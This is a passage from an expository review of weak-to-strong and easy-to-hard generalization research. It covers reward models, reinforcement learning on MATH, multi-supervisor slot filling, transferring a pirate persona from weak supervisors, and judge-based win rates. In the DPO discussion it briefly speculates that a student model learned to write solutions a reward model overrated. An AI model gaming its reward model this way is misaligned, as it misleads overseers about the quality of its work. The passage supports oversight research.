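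The method is also meant to save computing time. Training R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors, and the transfer to R1-Distill-7B took about 4 hours on 8. Reinforcement learning directly on the 7B model took about 320 hours on 32 processors and gave lower accuracy for the same number of steps. Training the small model and then transferring to the larger one therefore took about half the computing time. Feng and colleagues report a much larger saving for Qwen3-1.7B (4 hours on 8 processors, against at least a week on 32 for another team's reinforcement learning), but that comparison excludes the time needed to train the small model.

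The transfer needs only problems for the student to attempt, without known answers, but the reinforcement learning on the small model needs those answers, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' supervisor models. So the method reduces the compute needed to reuse answers that people already have, but doesn't by itself provide supervision on problems that nobody can check.

It can also go wrong if the student strays too far from text the small models are likely to produce. Both versions may then give a token a tiny probability, and the ratio between two tiny numbers can be large without meaning much. In one test, raising the student's output limit during training from 2,000 tokens to 6,000 lowered its AIME score from 48.8% to 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small models' ratios became unreliable late in the longer solutions. The best value of α also differed between pairs of models,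 and a higher average reward didn't reliably mean a better student. The researchers adjust α automatically during training, but they compared settings by the same AIME scores they use to report success. Someone working on problems without known answers wouldn't have such scores.

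## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

The weak supervisors described so far answered every question they were given and got many wrong. A person overseeing a very capable model might instead solve easy problems reliably and hard ones not at all. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on easy problems with correct solutions, then testing it on hard problems of the same kind. Improvement on the hard problems is called easy-to-hard generalization.

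Both designs simulate a supervisor of limited ability. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels every problem, and the student may copy its errors. In the easy-to-hard design, the labels contain few errors, but the student gets none for the hard problems, which matter most. The designs can overlap, since filtering out a weak model's low-confidence answers also removes most of the hard questions. A human supervisor would probably fall between the two, getting some hard problems right without always knowing which ones.

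### Easy examples in the prompt

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared easy and hard training data on four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (part of MMLU), general-knowledge questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), and GSM8K. They used seven measures of difficulty, though not all of them on every dataset. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty:

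- the school grade a question belongs to
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking it demands, from remembering to evaluating
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps

The seventh measure of difficulty is how poorly models of about 7 billion parameters predict the right answer. The measures often disagreed about which questions were hard, but the main model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly every measure.

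The main model was Llama-2-70b, which Yang and colleagues also used as their student. In the main experiments, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and they count this as a form of training. They express the result as the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (score after easy examples − untrained score) / (score after hard examples − untrained score)

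All three scores are on hard test questions. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's score without examples as its baseline, because Hase and colleagues found that an untrained strong model can greatly outscore a trained weak one.

The share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. But on ARC and MMLU, the model only had to choose among four options. Only StrategyQA and GSM8K used generated reasoning. Of the four main results, only the one for ARC is precise:

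| | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| MMLU | high school | college | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |

For GSM8K, the true figure could plausibly be from 19% to 139%. For StrategyQA, the data are consistent with easy examples not helping at all. Fine-tuning on 160 problems instead of prompting kept the other three datasets within the 70% to 100% range, but GSM8K did worse. When the GSM8K test included problems of every difficulty, easy and hard examples were about equally useful.

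The GSM8K figure also depends heavily on the low untrained score. Across all difficulty levels, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight. Much of that gain may come from seeing any worked solutions at all, since Yang and colleagues got almost the same score from this model with four unchecked solutions by the much weaker Gemma-2b. For example, if a model scores 5% untrained, 25% with easy examples and 30% with hard ones, the gap recovered is 80%. If a trivial example that only showed the format had first raised the starting score to 20%, the same two results would give 50%.

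Hase and colleagues tested whether format alone could explain their results, using trivially simple examples for MMLU and StrategyQA. Scores still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so they concluded that the model learned more than the format. They didn't run this test on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored by far the lowest.

Easy data worked less well when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. But in tests with a simple classifier on multiple-choice questions, easy data more often than not gave better results than hard data for the same money if hard data cost twice as much. It also did better if 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

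### Whose idea of difficulty

A problem that people find hard may be easy for a language model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, therefore rated questions by the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

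probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance if its ability is one unit below.

Most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with these ratings. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes made a model worse than it was before training. Neither easy nor hard data improved results consistently across the full range of difficulty.

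This disagrees with the optimistic conclusion of Hase and colleagues, but the way they measured difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the number of steps was one of the better human measures on GSM8K. The models' starting points also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models already tuned to follow instructions, which don't need examples to learn how to present an answer. Fine-tuning these models on a narrow set of questions can improve them less and do more harm to their existing abilities.

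### Fine-tuning on the easy levels of MATH

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran the most detailed test with written mathematics. They provided solutions for the easy problems (levels 1 to 3 of MATH) but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, as students and tested them on MATH500.

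Human-written MATH solutions skip many steps, so Sun and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by stronger models. Some came from PRM800K, a collection generated by a version of GPT-4 and the source of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The others came from MetaMath, which was generated by ChatGPT. Training on the easy problems was therefore ordinary distillation from stronger models rather than learning from a weak supervisor.

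Final-answer accuracy after fine-tuning, with one answer per problem, was:

| | Easy levels only | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| 34B, PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| 7B, MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| 34B, MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 |

Leaving hard problems out of training lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points, or 4 to 16 test questions. The 7B model did no worse on the hard test problems, however. On MetaMath, it solved 14.9% of them after training on easy levels, 13.7% after training on all levels and 15.3% after training on hard levels only. These scores differ by at most four of MATH500's 262 hard problems. Easy solutions were therefore about as useful as hard ones for this model, although it still failed about 85% of the hard problems.

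### Using a reward model to choose among solutions

Sun and colleagues expected a model trained to judge solutions to do better on hard problems than one trained to write solutions. A hard problem may need a long solution, but many of the steps resemble steps in easy problems, and checking a step doesn't require finding it.

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on the easy levels. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct. It was trained on the student's own solutions to easy problems, labelled by checking their final answers. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, using labels from people (for PRM800K) or automatic estimates (for MetaMath). The researchers also trained a third model on both outcome and step labels. This combined model performed best when the step labels came from people, but adding outcome labels made little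 difference when the step labels were automatic.

The judge scores many sampled solutions to a test problem, and the final answer is chosen by weighted vote. A solution's score is the product of the estimated probabilities that its steps are correct. The scores of all solutions with the same final answer are added up, and the answer with the highest total wins.

In the earlier problem about John's roommates, for example, three of five solutions omit the doubling and give 15, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The other two give 25, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A plain majority vote picks 15, but the weighted vote picks 25, by 1.5 to 0.4.

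With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% on MATH500 (presumably an average over several draws, since 52.5% of 500 is not a whole number). More than half of the improvement over a single answer came from majority voting, which does not use the reward model. A vote among 256 solutions had already raised the easy-trained 34B model from 24.8% to 46.0% with PRM800K, and from 32.2% to 43.4% with MetaMath.

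Sun and colleagues found that the weighted vote consistently beat the plain one, with a larger advantage on hard problems than on easy ones. A 7B reward model also improved the 34B student's answers, a form of weak supervision in which the smaller model only has to recognise good solutions.

Picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than the weighted vote. The researchers suspect that their reward models were too weak for this. Among hundreds of solutions, the one with the highest score may well be a wrong one that the reward model overrated, whereas the weighted vote also depends on how many solutions agree.

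They found similar benefits in programming, on a benchmark called APPS. After training only on introductory problems, each student wrote 16 programs for each test problem, and an outcome reward model picked one. The 34B student solved 35 of 400 harder problems this way, compared with 19 when it wrote a single program. The 7B student solved 18, compared with 9.

### Where reinforcement learning helped

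Sampling hundreds of solutions to every problem is expensive, so Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train the student. Their main method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeats three steps:

1. The student writes solutions to a batch of training problems.
2. The process reward model scores them. For easy problems, a program also checks the final answer.
3. Training makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so, while limiting how far the student can move in one update and from its starting point.

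With MetaMath, PPO raised the 7B student from 28.8% to 34.0% on MATH500. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. The table converts the percentages to numbers of problems and adds several alternatives:

| Training after fine-tuning | Easy, of 238 | Hard, of 262 | All, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 | 28.8 |
| PPO, easy problems, answer check only | 121 | 40 | 32.2 |
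| PPO, all problems, reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0 |
| Repeated DPO, easy problems, reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0 |
| Repeated DPO, all problems, reward model | 118 | 28 | 29.2 |
| PPO, all problems, correct answers to all | 121 | 35 | 31.2 |

The student solved 26 more problems after PPO, 23 of them easy and three hard. The sampling error on the hard score is about six problems, so a gain of three could easily be due to chance. With PRM800K, where the student started from a lower score, it solved 41 more easy problems and seven more hard ones after PPO.

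The overall gain may also be slightly smaller than 5.2 points. The paper gives the fine-tuned student's score as 28.8% in the reinforcement learning results but 30.0% elsewhere, and the gain measured from 30.0% is 4.0 points.

The hard problems seem to have contributed little to training. Repeated DPO did just as well with easy problems alone. Adding the hard ones, judged by the reward model, cut the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. Perhaps the student learned to write solutions that the reward model scored too highly, though the researchers don't test this.

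Sun and colleagues emphasise that training with easy labels can beat training with labels for all levels. This held in their experiments, partly because the hard labels were of so little use. In all seven reinforcement learning runs that used correct answers to hard problems, the student ended up solving fewer hard problems than before. This may be because it solved so few that it rarely earned a reward, and some of those rewards may have been for correct answers it reached by luck. A method that made better use of the hard labels could still do much better than training on easy ones.

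The researchers also used accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide when to stop each run. Measuring that accuracy requires correct answers to hard problems, which a supervisor limited to easy ones wouldn't have.

PPO's small gain on hard problems is compatible with the larger gain from weighted voting, because the PPO test scores a single answer while weighted voting draws on many. Suppose the student solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. A single answer will almost certainly be wrong, but 256 attempts will contain about five correct solutions on average, and a good reward model can give them enough weight to win the vote. If PPO tripled the success rate to 6%, a single answer would still usually be wrong, and the table would show almost no improvement. Measuring pass@k on the hard problems before and after PPO would show whether the student had improved in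 this way.

### Problems deeper than the training set

Later work has mostly used computer-generated problems, which let researchers control exactly how much harder the test is than the training. The results depend strongly on the type of problem. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B Qwen model on the two lowest levels of complexity in various families of mathematics problems. On logic-grid puzzles harder than those in training, the model's accuracy rose by 53 points from about 30%. In geometry, the gain was 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 and stayed at 3% at level 5. Extending the training to level 4 didn't improve the level 5 score.

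Part of the explanation may be how hard the training problems are relative to what the model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled this by pretraining their own small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

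Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on problems of 2 to 10 operations but not pass@128. The models became more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Training on 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, also raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the models could hardly solve before. The best training problems were those the model usually failed but occasionally solved. The PPO results on MATH are consistent with this, since the student trained on easy problems improved mostly on similar ones.

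Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves in one of several. Finding these problems requires checking the answers, so a supervisor who can only check problems well within the model's ability could not find any.

Even well-chosen training has a limit. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logic problems in which the model must find which of four conclusions follows from a list of facts and rules. A problem's depth is the number of rules the model must apply one after another. In a problem of depth two, the model might infer that Alice is a mammal because she has fur, and then that she isn't a bird because she is a mammal.

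Training on greater depths let the model solve problems deeper than any it had seen. In the richest form of logic, however, accuracy fell close to chance at about three times the maximum training depth, or about depth 42 for a model trained up to depth 14.

The amount of training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with depth according to

training steps ∝ depth^γ

where γ ranged from 1.05 for simple if-then rules to 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the first case and six times as much in the second. The order of the problems also mattered. In a version with "and" rules, γ was 1.33 when the depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 when all depths were mixed and 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest problems.

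Training only on hard problems can fail completely. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, a 2026 theoretical and experimental paper, models trained only on problems of the target difficulty didn't learn to solve them. Models trained on a mixture of simpler problems did, even when the mixture included no problems of the target difficulty. Training on only the very simplest problems also failed, so the easier problems had to cover a range of difficulty in this setting.

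Longer problems often require a model to combine skills, and practising each skill separately may not be enough. In the *OMEGA* experiments, the model learned each skill in a pair well but mostly failed on problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4B model trained this way scored 69.39% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. A 30B model scored 78.38%, compared with 58.49%.

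A model may need to see some problems that combine calculations before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five calculations. This helped a model whose earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not one that had practised only single calculations. The paper notes that this result is in tension with other work, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Ordinary pretrained models have probably seen many multi-part problems, which might explain some of the disagreement.

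A problem's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned to split the work evenly between shallow parts before they learned solutions that required one long chain of steps, and some of the long chains remained difficult.

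Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning can also generalize to harder problems if the training data includes the reasoning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained on written reasoning did better than models trained only on answers when tested on harder versions of two puzzles: a card game with five cards instead of the usual number, and a box-pushing game with larger grids and more boxes. The answer-only models seemed to rely on shortcuts that stopped working when the puzzles became harder. Shi and colleagues had also found that bare answers were poor training data.

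These experiments all make problems harder mainly by adding steps, objects or combinations. A hard competition problem may instead require an idea that the easy problems do not. *OMEGA* included problems that look like the training problems but cannot be solved by the familiar method, such as an equation that requires an unusual substitution instead of a search through possible roots. After reinforcement learning on the familiar problems, accuracy on most of the unfamiliar ones stayed near zero. In one family, about matrix rank, the model had done unusually well on the unfamiliar problems before training, and its score fell afterward.

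## Generation tasks with a reference output or a required style

The agreement filter and self-consistency both need a final answer that a program can compare, so neither works directly on free text, where ten replies to the same request will usually all differ. A free-text reply can also be partly right. It has a style as well as content, so a student trained on a weak supervisor's replies may pick up the supervisor's tone along with its mistakes.

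### Slot filling with several weak supervisors

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task only slightly freer than classification. The model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out the details the assistant needs, called slots. The prompt lists 55 possible slot types. For "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", the reference output is a single slot, time, with the value "3 and 45 pm".

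The metric, SLU-F1, gives partial credit where an exact-match check would give zero. Suppose a model writes only "45 pm". Both words are right (a precision of 1), but the output has only two of the four reference words (a recall of 0.5). The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. SLU-F1 combines a word score of this kind with a similar character score.

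The supervisors were five models with about 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters. Each learned from 2,000 requests with reference outputs, then labelled another 2,000 for the student, Llama-2-7B. The weak floors ranged from 0.651 to 0.680, and the strong ceiling was 0.748.

With one supervisor at a time, naive weak fine-tuning recovered at most 40% of the gap. The student of OPT-1.3B scored slightly below its supervisor, and the student of TinyLlama did no better than its own. (The paper prints TinyLlama's student at 0.667 with a PGR of 0.000. That PGR requires a score of 0.676, so two digits have probably changed places.)

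### Combining the supervisors' outputs

Cui and colleagues compared three ways of using several supervisors:

- The student trains on every supervisor's output, and a weighted average combines the losses.
- Each supervisor proposes five outputs. All the supervisors then score the pooled proposals by how probable they find them, and the student trains on the winner. Cui and colleagues call this joint decoding.
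- The student learns a distribution over the supervisors' labels, token by token. This is the Bayesian method.

The Bayesian method uses the probability that each supervisor gave to its own words to distinguish confident labels from doubtful ones. Because the models split words into tokens differently, Cui and colleagues multiply the weak model's token probabilities to get a probability for the whole word, then divide it among the student's tokens. If the weak model wrote a word in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the word gets 0.72. A student that splits the word elsewhere might have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 for its two pieces. The method then sets targets of about 0.88 and 0.82, which also multiply to 0.72. It divides the remaining probability at each position among the other tokens in proportion to the student's own predictions.

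For each possible token, the student outputs a positive number α, and its probability for the token is α divided by the sum of all the αs. Values of 2, 1 and 1 give the first token a probability of 50%, and so do 200, 100 and 100, but the larger values express more certainty. When the label is token t, training minimises

log(sum of all α / α of token t) + penalty

The first term is the same for both sets of values. The penalty grows with the evidence the student assigns to tokens other than t, so it discourages unjustified certainty.

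These are the SLU-F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

| | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.702 | 0.696 |
| Three supervisors, all outputs | 0.711 | 0.694 |
| Three supervisors, joint decoding | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Five supervisors, all outputs | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Five supervisors, joint decoding | 0.671 | 0.675 |
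| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, applied here to each token, lowered the score for four of the five single supervisors. It helped only slightly with the Bayesian method.

Most of the improvement over a single supervisor came from using several. Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian method beat simple averaging by 0.002, while scores varied by 0.010 or more between runs. Using five supervisors also gave the student five target texts for each request instead of one. Training the student on five sampled outputs from a single supervisor would show whether the supervisors' differing errors contributed to the improvement or whether it came only from the extra text.

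The supervisors' weights are another reason for doubt. Cui and colleagues say they based the weights on the weak models' performance, but BLOOM-1B1, the least accurate supervisor, got one of the two highest weights, and TinyLlama, the second most accurate, got one of the two lowest. The weights follow the order of the PGR values that the students reached when each was trained with a single supervisor and the confidence loss. Calculating PGR requires reference outputs, which weak-to-strong training is supposed to do without. With equal weights, the Bayesian method scored 0.715, about the same as simple averaging with the chosen weights.

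The token probabilities had a clearer effect. When the Bayesian method treated every token from the weak supervisors as certain, the student scored 0.656, below the average supervisor. Including the target token's probability raised the score to 0.704, and spreading the remaining probability over the other tokens raised it to 0.721.

Joint decoding failed with five supervisors because one of them, TinyLlama, was bad at scoring outputs. The student reached 0.706 when TinyLlama only proposed outputs, but 0.671 when it also scored them. Cui and colleagues suggest that TinyLlama is poor at the task, but its own score was the second highest of the five, so a model can apparently write acceptable outputs and still choose badly among other models' outputs.

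### Adding preference optimisation

After the Bayesian training, the student wrote several outputs for each request, and the five supervisors scored each output by the probability they assigned to its text. The highest-scoring output became the preferred example in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Yang and colleagues had chosen their pairs by majority vote on the final answer, which isn't possible for these tasks.

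Since the supervisors will sometimes rank a pair the wrong way round, Cui and colleagues used a cautious version of DPO:

loss = 0.9 × DPO(better, worse) + 0.1 × DPO(worse, better)

The second term treats each pair as if it had a 10% chance of being reversed, which keeps the student from becoming too sure of any ranking.

All three runs improved, but the average score rose only from 0.721 to 0.724. PGR, averaged over the five supervisors, rose from 67% to 71%. With the best supervisor alone as the baseline, the final PGR is about 65%.

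### Teaching a style without the errors

Slot filling has a reference output, so one score can cover everything that matters. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, wanted to measure separately what the student learned from its supervisor and what it lost. They used weak models to train a strong one to talk like a pirate. The persona is unrelated to whether an answer is true, so they could score persona and accuracy independently.

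The supervisors were Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, each instructed to answer as a pirate. The students, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, got no such instruction and had to learn the persona from the training data. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 100 from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. GPT-4o, which can misjudge replies, rated each one from 1 to 10 for content and for style, and the researchers averaged ten ratings.

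After training on Falcon's unaltered answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a TruthfulQA question about how porcupines attack. It greeted its "hearties", wrote that porcupines attack "by shooting their quills at their enemies", and pretended to fire some at the user. Porcupines can't shoot their quills, which come loose on contact. The reply scored 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

A single average would be 5.7, the same as for a correct reply in plain English that scored 9.0 for content and 2.4 for style. Separate scores are more informative because they distinguish a student that learned the persona but gave a false answer from one that learned nothing from its supervisor.

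Naive weak fine-tuning lowered the content score well below that of the untrained student, and worse supervisors caused larger drops. The training also caused failures other than false facts. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the untrained GPT-3.5-Turbo offered "conduct" and "construct". After training on Falcon's answers, it said in pirate language that it would be instructing the user to find rhymes, and gave none.

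### Rewriting the answers before training

Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model write new answers and then fine-tuning it on them. To get each answer, they prompt the model with five questions and the weak model's answers, followed by another question from the training set. The model picks up the pirate style from the examples but uses its own knowledge for the facts. Yang and colleagues used weak solutions as worked examples in much the same way.

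For instance, Falcon named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted with other pirate answers, kept the greeting but named the correct actor, Paul Newman.

The researchers compared this with two variants of ordinary weak training for GPT-4o-mini. In one, the weak model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. In the other, each question appeared twice in the training data, once with the weak answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own. This was a substitute for the confidence loss, which they couldn't apply to OpenAI's models. The scores below are averages over the four supervisors:

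| Training of GPT-4o-mini | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers and its own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Rewritten answers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Training through an intermediate model transferred the style but made the content much worse. Mixing in the student's own answers protected the content but lost most of the style. Rewriting did best on content in both tests. Its style score matched the intermediate model's on TruthfulQA but was 1.3 points lower on AlpacaEval.

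A second version of the method recovers some of the missing style. The strong model describes the common style of a batch of weak answers in one sentence, then answers the questions with that sentence as an instruction. The researchers also tried this on a more practical task, explaining science through analogies. Llama-2-7B had compared the principle of least action to a river running down a mountain, but included little physics. The strong model described the style as friendly and full of relatable examples, then compared the principle to finding the quickest route across a crowded city.

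On mathematics, the supervisors' solutions came from Yang and colleagues, and the judge required both the reasoning and the answer to be right. Naive training did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo and often made it substantially worse, while training on rewritten solutions improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, training on rewritten solutions beat naive training but improved little on the untrained model.

### When the weak answers carry an unwanted message

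Inferring the common style of the weak answers can backfire. In another experiment, the desired behaviour was to write more often about women in jobs such as engineer or physicist. The training data were short biographies of famous women, with errors deliberately added by a language model. One biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. When the strong model tried to infer what the biographies had in common, it picked up the belittling of women's achievements.

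Somerstep and colleagues therefore gave it one biography at a time and simply asked it to improve the answer:

| | Accuracy, 0 to 10 | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, untrained | 8.97 | 71% |
| Trained on faulty biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| Trained on improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 8.76 | 92% |
| Trained on faulty biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| Trained on improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

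The accuracy test covered the same women as the training data, so the naive student had been trained on false statements about them. Its loss of accuracy is therefore less surprising than a loss on unrelated questions would be. GPT-4o-mini also had little to learn, since 92% of its stories were already about women.

The improved biographies weren't always correct. One faulty text had turned the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen into a marine biologist whose work helped save a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The strong model restored her profession but kept the invented ship. (She had in fact worked on the system that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home.)

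### Why naive training keeps the errors

Somerstep and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that naive training can't fully succeed. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The strong model is a mixture of response patterns, such as personas, and already contains the desired one.
2. The weak model uses the desired pattern, but with systematic errors.
3. Each pattern is a linear function from a question to a number, and the patterns are unrelated to one another.
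4. Fine-tuning finds a compromise between fitting the weak answers and staying near the starting model.

Write W for the supervisor's squared error and S for the untrained student's. Let a be the weight the student already gives to the desired pattern, c the similarity between the supervisor's version of that pattern and the correct one, and η the pull towards the starting model. Then

expected error ≥ [W + η² × S + η × (1 − a) × (1 − c)] / (1 + η)²

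With no pull (η = 0), the student copies the supervisor and its error is at least W. With a very strong pull, the student hardly changes and its error approaches S. More weak data doesn't help, because the student is averaging two models that are both wrong.

If W is 0.4, S is 0.5, a is 0.5, c is 0.8 and η is 1, the bound is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.25. A student close to that bound would be better than both its supervisor and the untrained student. The result therefore rules out complete recovery under these assumptions, but not the gains that Burns and colleagues found.

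The second assumption matters a great deal because, if the supervisor's errors are random, a student with no pull towards its starting point still converges on the right answer, though it needs more data than it would with correct labels. The argument also differs from Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's, in which the student can't easily represent the supervisor's mistakes because similar texts have correct labels. Here the student can represent the mistakes exactly, so nothing in the training steers it towards the right answer.

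Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for a nonlinear model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A suitably pretrained student first improves and can outperform its supervisor, then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more favourable account of naive training. In its model, the student learns an easy, specialised skill from the supervisor and keeps harder, general abilities from pretraining. Too much training on weak labels can make the student forget those abilities. The pirate experiment fits this description, with the persona as the specialised skill and factual knowledge as the general ability. If the explanation is right, stopping earlier might have transferred some of the style with less damage to the content. Scoring style and content at several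 points during training would test this.

### What rewriting leaves behind

In the 2024 theory, rewriting avoids the limit on naive training. With m weak examples in the prompt, the student's error is at most a constant multiple of

noise + e^(−ρm) × (1 − a) / a

The noise shrinks as the number of rewritten answers grows. The constant ρ is larger when the supervisor is closer to the correct pattern, so a worse supervisor needs more examples. The examples only have to show which pattern to use, and an answer written in pirate style does this even if its facts are wrong.

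Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) qualify this result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They drop the restriction to linear patterns and ask how much of the result holds when the strong model is unsure which pattern the examples show. If the model recognises the pirate persona 90% of the time and otherwise answers in its usual style, a tenth of the rewritten answers are in the wrong style, and a student trained on them reproduces that mixture. Rewriting the answers to more questions in the same way doesn't remove the error.

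A longer prompt can reduce the doubt about which pattern is desired, as the earlier theory predicts, but generally can't remove it, because any finite set of examples leaves some probability for other patterns. Correcting one weak answer at a time works well when the wrong patterns would have produced very different answers. It can fail badly if the supervisor's faults make its answer look atypical of the desired pattern, because the strong model has no information about those faults.

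The 2025 paper supports this with a test on GSM8K. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned more from rewritten solutions than from weak ones, and the most from solutions by GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o is an imperfect test of the theory. The theory's ideal student uses only patterns the strong model already has, but GPT-4o is a better model and may have taught GPT-3.5-Turbo something new.

As an alternative, the researchers propose to identify the patterns explicitly:

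1. Separate the strong model's outputs into their underlying patterns.
2. Estimate from the weak outputs how often each pattern should occur.
3. Match the weak model's patterns to the strong model's.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each pattern with the frequencies from the weak outputs.

In theory, this procedure converges on the desired model as the data grows, provided that the patterns can be distinguished and the weak version of each resembles its own counterpart more than any other. The researchers describe the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

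They tried a simplified version on a persona task with GPT-4o-mini as the student. They grouped the strong model's outputs with a standard clustering program, then fine-tuned the model on the group most similar to the weak answers. Naive training again lowered the content score, and rewriting preserved it but transferred the style only partly. Training on the selected group preserved the content score and transferred the style. The strong model's outputs already included the desired persona in this setting, so the weak answers were needed only to identify the right group. If a strong model hardly ever produces the desired behaviour unprompted, there may be no such group.

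## Instruction following and chat scored by judge models

Talking like a pirate is a narrow skill, whereas developers of chat assistants want a model that helps with whatever people ask but declines harmful requests. They usually train for this on comparisons between answers, and researchers call a model trained this way aligned. Several experiments try to transfer alignment from a small aligned model to a larger one. Most chat requests have no reference answer, so the results come almost entirely from judge models.

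### What a win rate measures

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a fixed reference model's. At 50%, the judge picks each model equally often. The score depends on the judge, the reference and the prompts, so win rates from different setups aren't comparable.

These experiments repeatedly use two benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, which has about 805 varied prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts taken from a public site where people compare models. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 judges the answers on both. It also writes the reference answers for AlpacaEval 2, so if it favours its own style, every other model gets a lower score on that benchmark.

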